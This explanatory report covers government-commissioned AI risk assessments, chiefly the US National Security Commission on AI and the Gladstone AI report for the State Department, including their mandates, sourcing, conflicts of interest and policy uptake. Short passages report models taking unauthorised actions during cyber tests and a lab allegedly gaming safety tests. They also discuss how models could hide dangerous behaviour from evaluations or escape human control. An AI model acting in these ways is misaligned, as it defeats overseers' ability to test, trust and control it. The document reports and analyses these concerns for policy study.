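# Government-commissioned assessments of AI risk: how they are made, what evidence they use, and what became of them

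## What a government-commissioned AI risk assessment is

A government-commissioned AI risk assessment is a report on the dangers of artificial intelligence that a government, or a body of governments, has paid for, convened a panel to write, or required by law. Consultants, professors, former executives or civil servants may write it. Since 2018 the United States, Britain, France, California, a group of about thirty countries and the United Nations have each ordered at least one.

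Most of these reports deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and with the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and analyse images, whereas older AI systems usually did one job. Developers make such models by running very large amounts of computation over very large collections of data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. An assessment's date matters because newer models soon replace the leading ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models as of March 2025. Less than a year later, the *International AI Safety Report* gave Claude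 Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples, and those now have successors too.

### Why governments look outside

Governments do not build the AI systems they assess and mostly cannot inspect them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, reported that 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 came from private companies. Companies therefore make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. These companies are often foreign, since institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13.

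Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to follow changes in AI and adapt their rules, according to the panel, and government experts mainly receive whatever test data developers choose to share. Companies know what they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. They accept that firms have decent reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but add that it can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted work without a licence.

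Commissioning a report does not by itself give a ministry access to companies' AI models. A professor without that access is in the same position as the ministry that hired her. The ministry gets her judgement, her reading of the research and perhaps her contacts, and it gets them faster than it could pass a law. Passing a law usually takes years, while the best models improve from month to month. There is a separate dispute about how much evidence a government should want before it acts.

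### The forms a commission takes

The simplest form is a contract with a private firm. In late 2022 the US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company founded the year before, to assess the risks of advanced AI. In the GZERO interview *Avoiding extinction*, the firm's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that he and his colleagues had been briefing officials, "from cabinet secretaries to working-level action officers", before they came across a State Department team that wanted the work done. The firm had therefore helped create the demand for its own assessment, which is common in consulting but relevant to how one reads the result.

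A legislature can instead create a commission by statute, giving it a legal standing that a contractor lacks. The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence this way, in section 1051 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The secretaries of Defense and Commerce chose some of the commissioners, and the senior Republicans and Democrats on the armed services, commerce and intelligence committees chose the others, according to a 2019 press release from the commission.

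Presidents, governors and prime ministers can also request an assessment directly. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three people for a report on how the state should handle generative AI: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They brought in scholars from their own institutions. A year earlier Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister of France, announced a commission with a wider membership, drawn from culture, business, technology and research, according to the French data centre CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*.

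International panels are harder to set up, because states want a say in who sits on them. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned it, according to the IISD, a research institute that follows international negotiations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but a separate team of writers, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decides what goes in. The United Nations gave states more say by having its General Assembly appoint the authors, from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* about its panel.

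Finally, a government can do the work itself. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and its staff have since tested more than 30 leading models. For two years they shared their results mainly with other parts of government and the AI companies, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such an institute comes closest to solving the access problem, because its staff can work with the models directly. The drawback is that the same government both commissions and writes the assessment.

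### What falls outside the term

Parliamentary inquiries look similar, but elected politicians write and sign them. The French parliament's science office published one on generative AI by a deputy, Sabatou, and two senators, Chaize and Narassiguin. It compared France's strategy with nearly 20 others and made 18 recommendations. The American commission resembles a parliamentary inquiry in that a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives called it "a commission created by this committee", but Congress gave the writing to appointees who were separate from its own committees.

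AI companies publish their own risk reports. In 2025, twelve of them issued or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. They also publish "model cards", which describe how they trained and tested a particular model. The company describing a model's dangers therefore also profits from releasing it. A few jurisdictions have started to turn some of these practices into legal duties, which makes the documents more regular, but the companies still write them. Commissioned authors rely heavily on these documents because they have nothing better.

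A few documents are borderline cases. One is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers, officials and company staff that Singapore's government organised in May 2026. Casper, Mindermann and their co-writers call it a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It deals more with which research to fund than with how large the dangers are, so it is not one of the seven cases.

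### From mandate to response

A report starts with a mandate, the instruction that fixes its question. The mandate often determines what kind of report results, and it usually explains why one report has a list of demands and another has none. Congress told its commission to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security, in the words quoted by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020), so the commissioners had to treat risk as part of a larger question about keeping ahead. France's commission was told to make practical proposals, and it made 25. The UN resolution calls for assessments that are relevant to policy without prescribing policy, and only for non-military AI.

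The next step is choosing authors, who may have conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or political stakes that could bias their judgement or appear to. People who understand frontier AI well often work for AI companies, invest in them or campaign about them. Some bodies ask members to declare their interests, and may or may not publish the declarations. The secretariat, the staff who organise the work and often draft or edit the text, can matter as much as the named authors. The *International AI Safety Report*'s secretariat is based partly in Britain's AI Security Institute.

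The authors then gather evidence in one or more ways. In an evidence synthesis, they review and weigh published research without adding new data. Bengio and colleagues worked this way, with a cut-off of December 2025. In expert elicitation, they ask knowledgeable people for judgements or probabilities, either in conversation or by a fixed procedure with recorded answers. Gladstone AI's interviews with more than 200 people were closer to conversation. Britain's institute runs its own tests. The California group also looked at the history of how governments handled the early internet, consumer products and energy.

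Outside review varies more than any other part of these assessments. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025, named 24 reviewers, took public comments, and then listed the criticisms and what they had changed. Drafts of the *International AI Safety Report* go to subject specialists, the state-nominated panel, senior academics, civil society groups, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Harris told GZERO that weapons experts from across the US government had challenged his firm's analysis and recommendations in workshops. If the workshops went as he describes, the review was demanding, but outsiders cannot check his account.

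The pool of reviewers and authors is small. Bengio reviewed the California draft, chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers of the California report, also belong to the international report's writing group. Agreement between these documents is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reports would be.

Commissioned reports often carry a disclaimer, so a government can pay for a report without committing itself to the findings. The first page of the Gladstone report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), has a notice that the authors' views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State". Disclaimers can also protect authors' independence. Members of the UN panel accept responsibility for their text, and in return UN officials do not get to approve it. By contrast,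 in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK government presents the findings of Britain's institute as its own evidence and promises to use them in policy decisions.

The official response can be a law, a hearing, a press release or silence. California Governor Gavin Newsom responded on the day of publication with a statement, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). He thanked the experts and devoted much of the statement to attacking a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, but did not commit California to any of the report's principles. In France, members of parliament questioned the commission's two co-chairs 13 days after the president received the report (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024).

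### Telling influence from resemblance

Checking whether a government later did what a report recommended doesn't establish whether the report changed policy. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, sorts the recommendations of a 2018 report by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani into those the state had mostly carried out by 2022, those it had mostly carried out since, and those still pending. This is a careful record of implementation, but it cannot show that the state acted because of Villani, since officials may have planned some of these measures anyway or copied them from a neighbouring country.

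Documented uptake means that a recommendation was adopted and a law, legislative analysis or official statement cites the report as a source. A parallel measure is a policy that resembles a recommendation but has no documented link to the report.

Suppose a country asks five professors for advice, and they recommend that AI companies tell a regulator about any serious accident within ten days. Eighteen months later, parliament passes that rule. If the official notes to the bill cite the professors, the rule is documented uptake. If the notes cite only an older rule for chemical plants, it is a parallel measure, even if the wording closely matches the recommendation and one of the professors tells a newspaper that the idea was hers.

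The test can miss a report's influence or overstate it. Officials use ideas without citing their source, and the public can trace little of the influence when results go mainly to officials and AI companies, as those of Britain's institute did for two years. A minister can also cite a respected report to support a decision she had already made. Documented uptake is therefore evidence of a connection, but the size of the report's effect remains a matter of judgement. The test also applies to one recommendation at a time, since a government may adopt a reporting duty and ignore a licensing scheme proposed in the same report.

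The influence of reports that recommend nothing is harder to trace, because there is nothing to adopt. The most one can look for is a law or official statement that credits the report with a finding or a definition. Bommasani and colleagues took their definition of artificial general intelligence from the *International AI Safety Report*, but that is one commissioned report drawing on another, which is still some way from a government using the definition in policy.

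### The seven cases

| Case | Who ordered it | Form | Authors | Year | Recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI | US Congress | Statutory commission | Appointed commissioners | Ordered 2018, final report 2021 | Yes |
| Gladstone AI report | US State Department | Contract with a private firm | Gladstone AI | Ordered 2022, published 2024 | Yes |
| Britain's in-house assessments | UK government | Government's own testing institute | Government staff | Institute from 2023, public trends report 2025 | No, mainly test results |
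| French AI commission | French prime minister | Commission convened by the executive | Members from several sectors, two co-chairs | Ordered 2023, published 2024 | Yes, 25 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments at the Bletchley summit, through the UK | International, with a state-nominated advisory panel | Independent writers under a chair | Ordered 2023, editions in 2025 and 2026 | No |
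| California frontier AI report | Governor of California | Academic working group | Scholars under three co-leads | Ordered 2024, published 2025 | Principles, with no position on any bill |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly | Standing international panel | 40 appointed experts | Ordered 2025, preliminary report 2026 | No |

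## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

The US Congress ordered the earliest of the seven assessments in August 2018. The commission that wrote it closed in October 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before today's frontier models existed. It studied national security, above all competition with China, and covered the dangers of AI as one part of that subject. The commission is a useful precedent mostly because outsiders learned a lot about how it worked. A privacy group sued to open its files, and reporters and a senator examined its chairman's investments.

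### Mandate and members

Congress gave the commissioners nine subjects to review, including the ethics of using AI in defence, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit that sued the commission. The commission received $10 million from the Defense Department's budget. It had to submit three reports and publish them, except for any classified annex.

Leaders of congressional committees appointed 12 of the commission's 15 members and cabinet secretaries appointed the other three, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The chairman, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google. As of December 2019, four other members held senior jobs at large technology companies: Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy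 ran Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs and Andrew Moore headed AI at Google Cloud. Gilman Louie was a partner in a venture capital firm, and Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology on behalf of US intelligence agencies. The other eight, including the vice chairman, former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, came mainly from research institutes, universities and past government posts. None of the 15 worked for a privacy or consumer group.

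Commissioners were legally federal employees, but they kept their day jobs. Jassy, for example, helped write advice on how the government should spend money on AI while he ran a business that sells the government cloud computing. The full commission met every other month, and its working groups met monthly.

### Briefings, closed meetings and five reports

The commissioners learned mostly by talking to people. They had received more than 100 briefings by the autumn of 2019. By the end they had spoken with hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government, some of them in classified sessions, according to the executive director's letter in the commission's *Final Report*. Agencies also lent them civilian and military staff. They do not seem to have had the power to compel testimony.

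The commission gathered expert opinion informally, and the letter shows the weakness of this method. It reports a consensus "among nearly all of our partners" that AI is enormously powerful, that the country urgently needs to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. The partners included federal agencies and technology companies, which stood to gain from higher spending, so their agreement that the government should spend more is not very strong evidence that it should.

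Records that EPIC obtained include an internal report on China that described the consequences of the country's AI surveillance as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The records also show that an outside presenter recommended AI tools for screening job applicants and told the commission that hiring quickly matters as much as deciding well.

The commission produced five reports. In the interim report of November 2019, Schmidt and Work wrote that AI developments "cannot be separated from emerging strategic competition with China". The final report came out on 1 March 2021. Later that month, Work told the U.S. House of Representatives that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. He also warned that AI was making cyber-attacks and disinformation campaigns more dangerous. To address both problems, the commission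 recommended fielding AI systems quickly and doubling federal spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

In its first year the commission worked almost entirely in private. It held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, none open to the public. EPIC requested records from the Defense Department in February 2019 and from the commission in September, and sued later that month after neither had provided any.

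EPIC relied on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents that a federal agency already holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires panels that advise the executive branch to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their papers available without waiting for a request.

Judge Trevor McFadden ruled first on the Freedom of Information Act claim, in December 2019. The act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words when it created the commission. The government argued that the commission only gave advice, and that courts had exempted purely advisory offices in the White House. McFadden ruled for EPIC, noting that the commission was not in the White House.

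The government then used this defeat to argue that the commission, as an agency, could not also be an advisory committee. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) rejected this argument in June 2020. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a panel is an advisory committee if a statute, the president or an agency set it up to advise the president or federal officials, unless all its members are full-time or permanent part-time federal staff. The government argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time staff. McFadden found that they were temporary, because Congress had appointed them for the life of a temporary body, and that they worked intermittently, because they had other jobs and met every month or two. He also noted that Congress had exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from the act in the same law and could have done the same for the AI commission,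 but had not.

EPIC had also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, which defines an agency more narrowly. McFadden dismissed those claims because the commission could not make binding decisions. However, he granted the same relief by writ of mandamus, a court order that makes officials carry out a legal duty. The commission now had to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records.

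The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). By then, the commissioners had been meeting for more than a year and had published their interim report. They held several more public meetings before approving the final report. EPIC received thousands of pages of documents, and it settled its records dispute with the commission in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). Once EPIC had the chance to comment, it asked for binding legal limits on AI, but the commissioners did not propose any.

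The Federal Advisory Committee Act also has gaps. In April 2021 a divided federal appeals court let a committee on drones keep its working groups' records secret (EPIC, 2021). The AI commission did much of its work in such groups, and EPIC had obtained their papers through the Freedom of Information Act. Congress can exempt a panel from the advisory committee act altogether, as it did with the Solarium Commission, and the State Department did not run its later contract with Gladstone AI as an advisory committee.

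### Eric Schmidt's investments

The commissioners had to declare their financial interests to the government, which did not have to publish the declarations. Schmidt's form was 38 pages long, compared with the usual dozen, according to EPIC (2021). Because he was a special government employee, a legal category for outside advisers, it was a crime for him to take a substantial part in a government matter that affected his own finances, punishable by up to five years in prison.

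In October 2022, a year after the commission closed, CNBC and the technology news site Protocol reported on Schmidt's holdings. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarized their reports in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin (Warren, 2022). She wrote that Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had invested in companies with large federal contracts, and that some of the investments and contracts dated from his time as chairman. The companies included Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had picked for contracts worth up to $950 million, and Duality Technologies, which won work from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt was chairman. He had also put his own money into Beacon, a freight company that uses AI. He had disclosed that investment to the government, but CNBC connected it to his public role.

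Warren considered this a clear conflict of interest because the commission's recommendations could send money to Schmidt and his business partners, who had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. The conflict is real but diffuse, since doubling federal AI research would help nearly everyone who owns shares in an AI company. It would be much worse if Schmidt had steered a recommendation towards one of his own companies, but Warren's letter does not describe such a case or cite any official finding that he broke a rule.

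Warren asked Austin whether Schmidt had received any waiver from the ethics rules, and whether officials had told any commissioner to sell investments or stay out of particular discussions. The commission was not part of the Defense Department, so it is unclear whether Austin's staff handled these checks. Warren proposed a law that would make agencies publish ethics and recusal information for members of advisory committees.

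In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* that a Schmidt foundation had put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investor with many AI companies in its portfolio. Two years after that investment, the commission's final report named Hillhouse as an example of the challenge facing the West. The group also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt's private venture, Schmidt Futures, asked commission staff to suggest people he could meet in China "in a personal capacity". A research director replied that they would be "happy to help out". Special government employees may not use staff time for private purposes, so this exchange looks like a more specific problem than the investments, although the emails do not show what help the staff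 gave. Schmidt Futures did not respond to the group's questions, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, declined to comment.

### How many recommendations became law

The usual figure for how many of the commission's recommendations became law comes from its own statement, reported by the trade site ExecutiveGov (2021), that more than 19 went into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. The commission also said Congress was considering others for the following year's act. The 2021 act became law two months before the final report came out, so those recommendations must have come from the earlier reports. Making recommendations early was sensible, because Congress passes a defence act every year and lawmakers look for things to put in it. But the commission was assessing its own influence, and a recommendation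 can "feature" in a law as copied text or as a loose resemblance.

There is better evidence that lawmakers used the reports. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik put some of the recommendations into the 2021 act and wanted more in the next one, according to the news site MeriTalk. Stefanik was the senior Republican on one of the subcommittees that questioned Schmidt about the final report in March 2021. Senator Joni Ernst, who had cosponsored the law creating the commission, appeared with Schmidt that May at an event held by the think tank Brookings (2021). The commission had supporters in Congress from the start, which probably helped its recommendations as much as the quality of its arguments did.

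The clearest documented uptake of the commission's recommendations is in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Section 247, reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA as *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, named the commission and required the Defense Secretary to report to Congress every year for two years on each recommendation that concerned his department. For each one, he had to give "a determination of whether the Secretary of Defense intends to implement the recommendation", with a timeline and a plan if he did, or "the analysis and justification" if he thought it inadvisable or not feasible. The section made the recommendations harder for the department to ignore, but did not adopt any of them.

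The commission's record on funding is more mixed. According to Warren, the Senate's version of the fiscal 2023 defence act included an extra $75 million to implement the commission's recommendations, in a line that named the commission. The $32 billion a year for AI research was still only a target in May 2024, when the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) urged Congress to reach it "as soon as possible" and credited the commission with the number. Schmidt claimed much larger effects. He said that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion" and that a similar team had had a similar effect on secret spending, though outsiders cannot check the second claim.

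The report's influence is also hard to separate from that of the people who wrote it, because they continued the work after the commission ended. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which is funded by a Schmidt family fund, hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, and its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, was the commission's executive director. In June 2025 the project filled a Washington convention centre with an AI exhibition for officers, executives and politicians, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. If Congress adopts one of the commission's ideas now, the cause may be the 2021 report or five years of lobbying by the commission's former staff.

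### What happened to the safety proposals

The final report's safety proposals were that federal agencies assess the risks and effects of AI systems, that an independent auditor examine those systems, that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (a federal watchdog) help oversee AI, and that a task force suggest legal restrictions. These proposals concerned the government's own use of AI. The commissioners did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. EPIC had told the Commission that it "cannot simply kick the can down the road," but the commissioners left any binding limits for the task force to work out.

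Congress acted on a small part of the commission's safety advice. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the fiscal 2023 defence act, cites the commission's paper on recommended practices for responsible AI by title, but requires the White House budget office only to consider those practices when it writes guidance for agencies. None of the measures that credit the commission creates the independent auditor or gives the privacy board its new role. The commission's tally of more than 19 enacted recommendations, as reported by ExecutiveGov, does not separate those on safety from those on spending and organisation.

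## The Gladstone AI report for the US State Department, 2022 to 2024

The State Department paid Gladstone AI $250,000 for its assessment, compared with the commission's $10 million. Because the department hired a contractor, nobody had to hold public meetings or release working papers. The three authors asked for much more than the commissioners had: a federal agency to license the most powerful AI models, a legal limit on the computation developers may use in training, and possible jail terms for people who put powerful models online for anyone to download.

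### Briefings, a tender and a contract

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, had a different AI company when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. They concluded from it that AI systems would keep improving as developers made them larger. They left their company and spent about a year doing safety research and briefing defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to VentureBeat. Their co-founder at Gladstone, Mark Beall, had worked on AI policy at the Defense Department.

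The brothers recalled in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* that the officials tended to agree the risks were serious but say that some other department was responsible. In late 2021 they found a part of the government that did have responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed the bureau. In October 2022 it put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won.

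So Gladstone assessed a risk it had itself raised the alarm about. It also had a commercial interest in the recommendations, because it sells AI training to government staff and its plan recommends that the government spend heavily on teaching officials about AI.

The client probably mattered as much. A nonproliferation bureau deals with dangerous materials, the few places that make them and the treaties that restrict them, and Gladstone's plan treats AI models in much the same way.

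The first part of the firm's work to be made public, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), described the state of the industry and the main risks. Its cover page mentions a State Department "grant", although public records show a contract. The 247-page action plan followed on 26 February 2024, and the firm published it on 11 March with the department's disclaimer on the first page. *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* (Egan) reported that a State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the plan and stressed that it did not represent the government's views. Asked about the plan, a White House spokeswoman praised President Biden's existing executive order on AI.

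The survey includes a forecast from November 2023, when Harris and colleagues thought it very likely that within three years AI systems would show at least some of a list of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, helping to design biological weapons and directing swarms of autonomous agents. By November 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with cyber capabilities that Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called unprecedented. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during cyber tests, some of which caused or could have caused real harm. The forecast has held up well, at least for cyber-attacks. Predicting how much damage such abilities will do is harder, and the firm's estimates of that are much weaker.

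### Whom Gladstone talked to

Harris and colleagues based the plan on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including officials from the American, British and Canadian governments, staff of large cloud computing providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier companies. Gladstone told CNN that it had spoken to technical and leadership teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the firm had also consulted academics in the United States and Britain, AI auditors and civil society groups, and had sought out people who doubt the risks.

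This is impressive access for a team of three, but they chose people by reputation and acquaintance. Harris said that they already knew who mattered in the field and had met many of them. That is a sensible way to find out what well-placed people think, but it doesn't reliably show how common a view is. The groups he listed also leave out the independent developers who build on freely available models, and the plan's most contested proposal would apply to them.

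The interviews that drew the most attention were with company employees who spoke anonymously. One said a lab's approach to safety was lax because the lab did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain a system as capable as a human, though the lab expected to build one soon. Technical staff at several companies doubted that their security would stop a determined thief from stealing a model. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* reports these accounts and notes that the Gladstone report names neither the people nor their companies.

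Jeremie Harris described the project to TIME as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who feared that their employers were heading for catastrophe, so worried people may have had more reason than contented ones to talk to Gladstone. Harris also said that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most worried. That may be because they know more, or because people who are already worried choose to work on risk, and interviews like these can't show which.

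One anonymous source with "direct knowledge" of a lab's practices believed that the lab was gaming its safety tests. Outsiders cannot check this accusation or tell which company should answer it, but they can check the argument that such tests are limited, which does not depend on the source being right. A company that knows the test questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, and teaching a model to hide a dangerous behaviour is easier than removing the behaviour. Tests can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

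Some of the employees' worries have since become public. Fortune reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter does not confirm what any particular person told Gladstone in 2023, but it makes it harder to dismiss the interviews as the complaints of a few disgruntled employees.

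The firm also tested its draft on specialists in weapons of mass destruction, in the workshops that Harris described to GZERO. These specialists know a lot about licensing, smuggling and emergency planning, so they were good critics of the recommendations. They were presumably less able to judge the more disputed half of the analysis, which is about whether a future AI system might escape human control.

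### The 4 to 20 percent estimates

Harris and colleagues also asked some experts at frontier companies how likely they thought an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" was in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. According to Egan, Harris and colleagues noted that these estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

The firm asked only "5-10" people for a number, according to a post by one of the Harris brothers. Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, published on the news site TheStreet, quotes the post. News stories put the range next to the figure of 200 interviews, so a reader could easily assume that a large share of the 200 had given a number.

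The range from the lowest to the highest answer is a poor summary of such a small sample. It would be the same if nine people had answered 4% and one had answered 20%, or the other way round. It also depends on how many people are asked, because an extra answer can widen it but never narrow it. Harris wrote that the 20% was something of an outlier, but that people working on the most advanced systems "gave higher numbers in every case". This would be alarming if it were a reliable pattern, but it could be chance in so small a sample. If five people answered and two of them worked on the most advanced systems, luck alone would give those two the highest numbers one time in ten.

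The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the sample. Human extinction is a global and irreversible effect, but arguably so are a close election decided by a faked recording and the publication of a powerful model, which cannot be recalled. One respondent may have been thinking of a pandemic and another of a change of government, and their estimates would then not be comparable. Formal methods of expert elicitation therefore define the outcome before asking for estimates.

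The range is high compared with the results of a larger survey. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Fortune. That figure has no one-year limit, whereas Gladstone's respondents were talking about 2024 alone. A 4% risk every year adds up to about 34% over ten years, and a 20% risk to about 89%. Either Gladstone's sources were much more pessimistic than most of their field or, as seems at least as likely, they were thinking of something much less severe than extinction.

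In 2024 there was no AI catastrophe that anyone would call global and irreversible in the sense the report described. This counts only slightly against the estimates, because a 20% chance of disaster leaves an 80% chance of a year without one. A reader who began 2024 thinking it equally likely that the true risk was 20% or close to zero should end the year putting the chance that the 20% figure was right at about 44%, down from 50%. For the 4% figure, the same calculation gives a fall from 50% to only 49%. It would take many years without a catastrophe, or many more forecasts by the same people, to show whether their forecasts were accurate.

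The range supports the modest conclusion that a few people inside the leading companies, asked in private, did not rule out a disaster within the year. State Department officials had good reason to want to know this, but they could not base any calculations on it.

### The action plan

Harris and colleagues organised their proposals into five "lines of effort". They worried that AI might advance too fast for ordinary policymaking to keep up, so the first line consists of steps the executive branch could take within one to three years: an AI Observatory to keep the government informed, interim safeguards for developers, a task force to oversee them, and controls on the supply of advanced chips and other inputs. The second would improve preparedness through training for officials, a system of warning signs and contingency plans for AI emergencies. The third would fund safety research and develop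 technical standards.

Under the fourth line, which has a horizon of four years or more, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to make rules and issue licences, and would set out who is liable when AI does harm. The fifth would extend all this abroad through international law, an International AI Agency to check that countries comply, and a joint regime with allies to control the supply chain.

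To decide how strict the rules should be, Gladstone borrowed the term "breakout time" from nuclear policy, where it means how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. In the report, it means how long an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model as good as the best one now available. The report gives the example of a set of rules that keeps this time at 18 months for a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. The government would use that time to notice and react, so the right length depends on how much warning its emergency planners need.

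A rough calculation shows how such a target turns into limits. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. To keep an actor from doing the same in less than eighteen months, or about 47 million seconds, its computing power must be limited to about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to train an equally good model, the limit must also be halved. Anyone who can download a finished model has no need to train one, so the limit no longer helps once such a model is publicly released.

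The plan sets two thresholds for training compute. Above the lower one, a developer would need the new agency's permission to train and release a model. Above the higher one, training would be illegal. TIME reported that the agency might, for example, set the higher threshold just above the level of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, then raise it as evidence of safety came in or lower it if existing models proved dangerous. The full text uses 10^25 operations as its example, which GPT-4 had already passed if Epoch's estimate is right. The firm has since insisted that these numbers only illustrate the method, because any real figure would soon be out of date. That is fair, but readers who want to know how the law would affect a company will look at the examples, since the plan gives no other numbers.

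It is slightly odd that the strictest rule applies to training, because Harris and colleagues had ranked training in their earlier survey as the least risky stage in a model's life, below testing, release and continuous learning after release. The choice makes more sense for enforcement, since a very large training run needs a great many specialised chips, and officials can track chips more easily than they can track what millions of people do with a model. The report suggested tying export licences for chips to built-in technology that would reveal whether somebody was using them for large training runs.

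The report also warns that limits on computation may eventually stop working, because developers need less computation for the same result as algorithms improve. It suggests that the new agency could then explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but acknowledges that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable.

Harris and colleagues wanted the authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The liability proposals are less precise. They cover civil and criminal responsibility along the whole supply chain, and emergency powers for the government to deal with fast-moving incidents.

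The Gladstone AI report acknowledged that some of its recommendations might be flawed and said that experts should vet them. It also noted that excessive regulation could harm innovation and competitiveness.

### What the critics said

The first complaints were about sampling. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment but referred VentureBeat to a social media post that he said summed up his view. The post apparently criticized the survey as unscientific, and someone replied that a Twitter poll would be more representative. This is a good objection to the 4 to 20 percent range but a much weaker one to the plan, because none of the plan's thresholds were based on that range.

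The plan depends more heavily on the claim that very capable AI systems might become uncontrollable. According to Krietzberg, the plan acknowledges that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future human-level system would behave dangerously, but adds that there is none that such a system would behave safely either. It relies on theoretical arguments and experiments with weaker systems, and acknowledges that this approach has significant limitations. It also acknowledges that companies promising human-level AI within a few years may have reasons to exaggerate.

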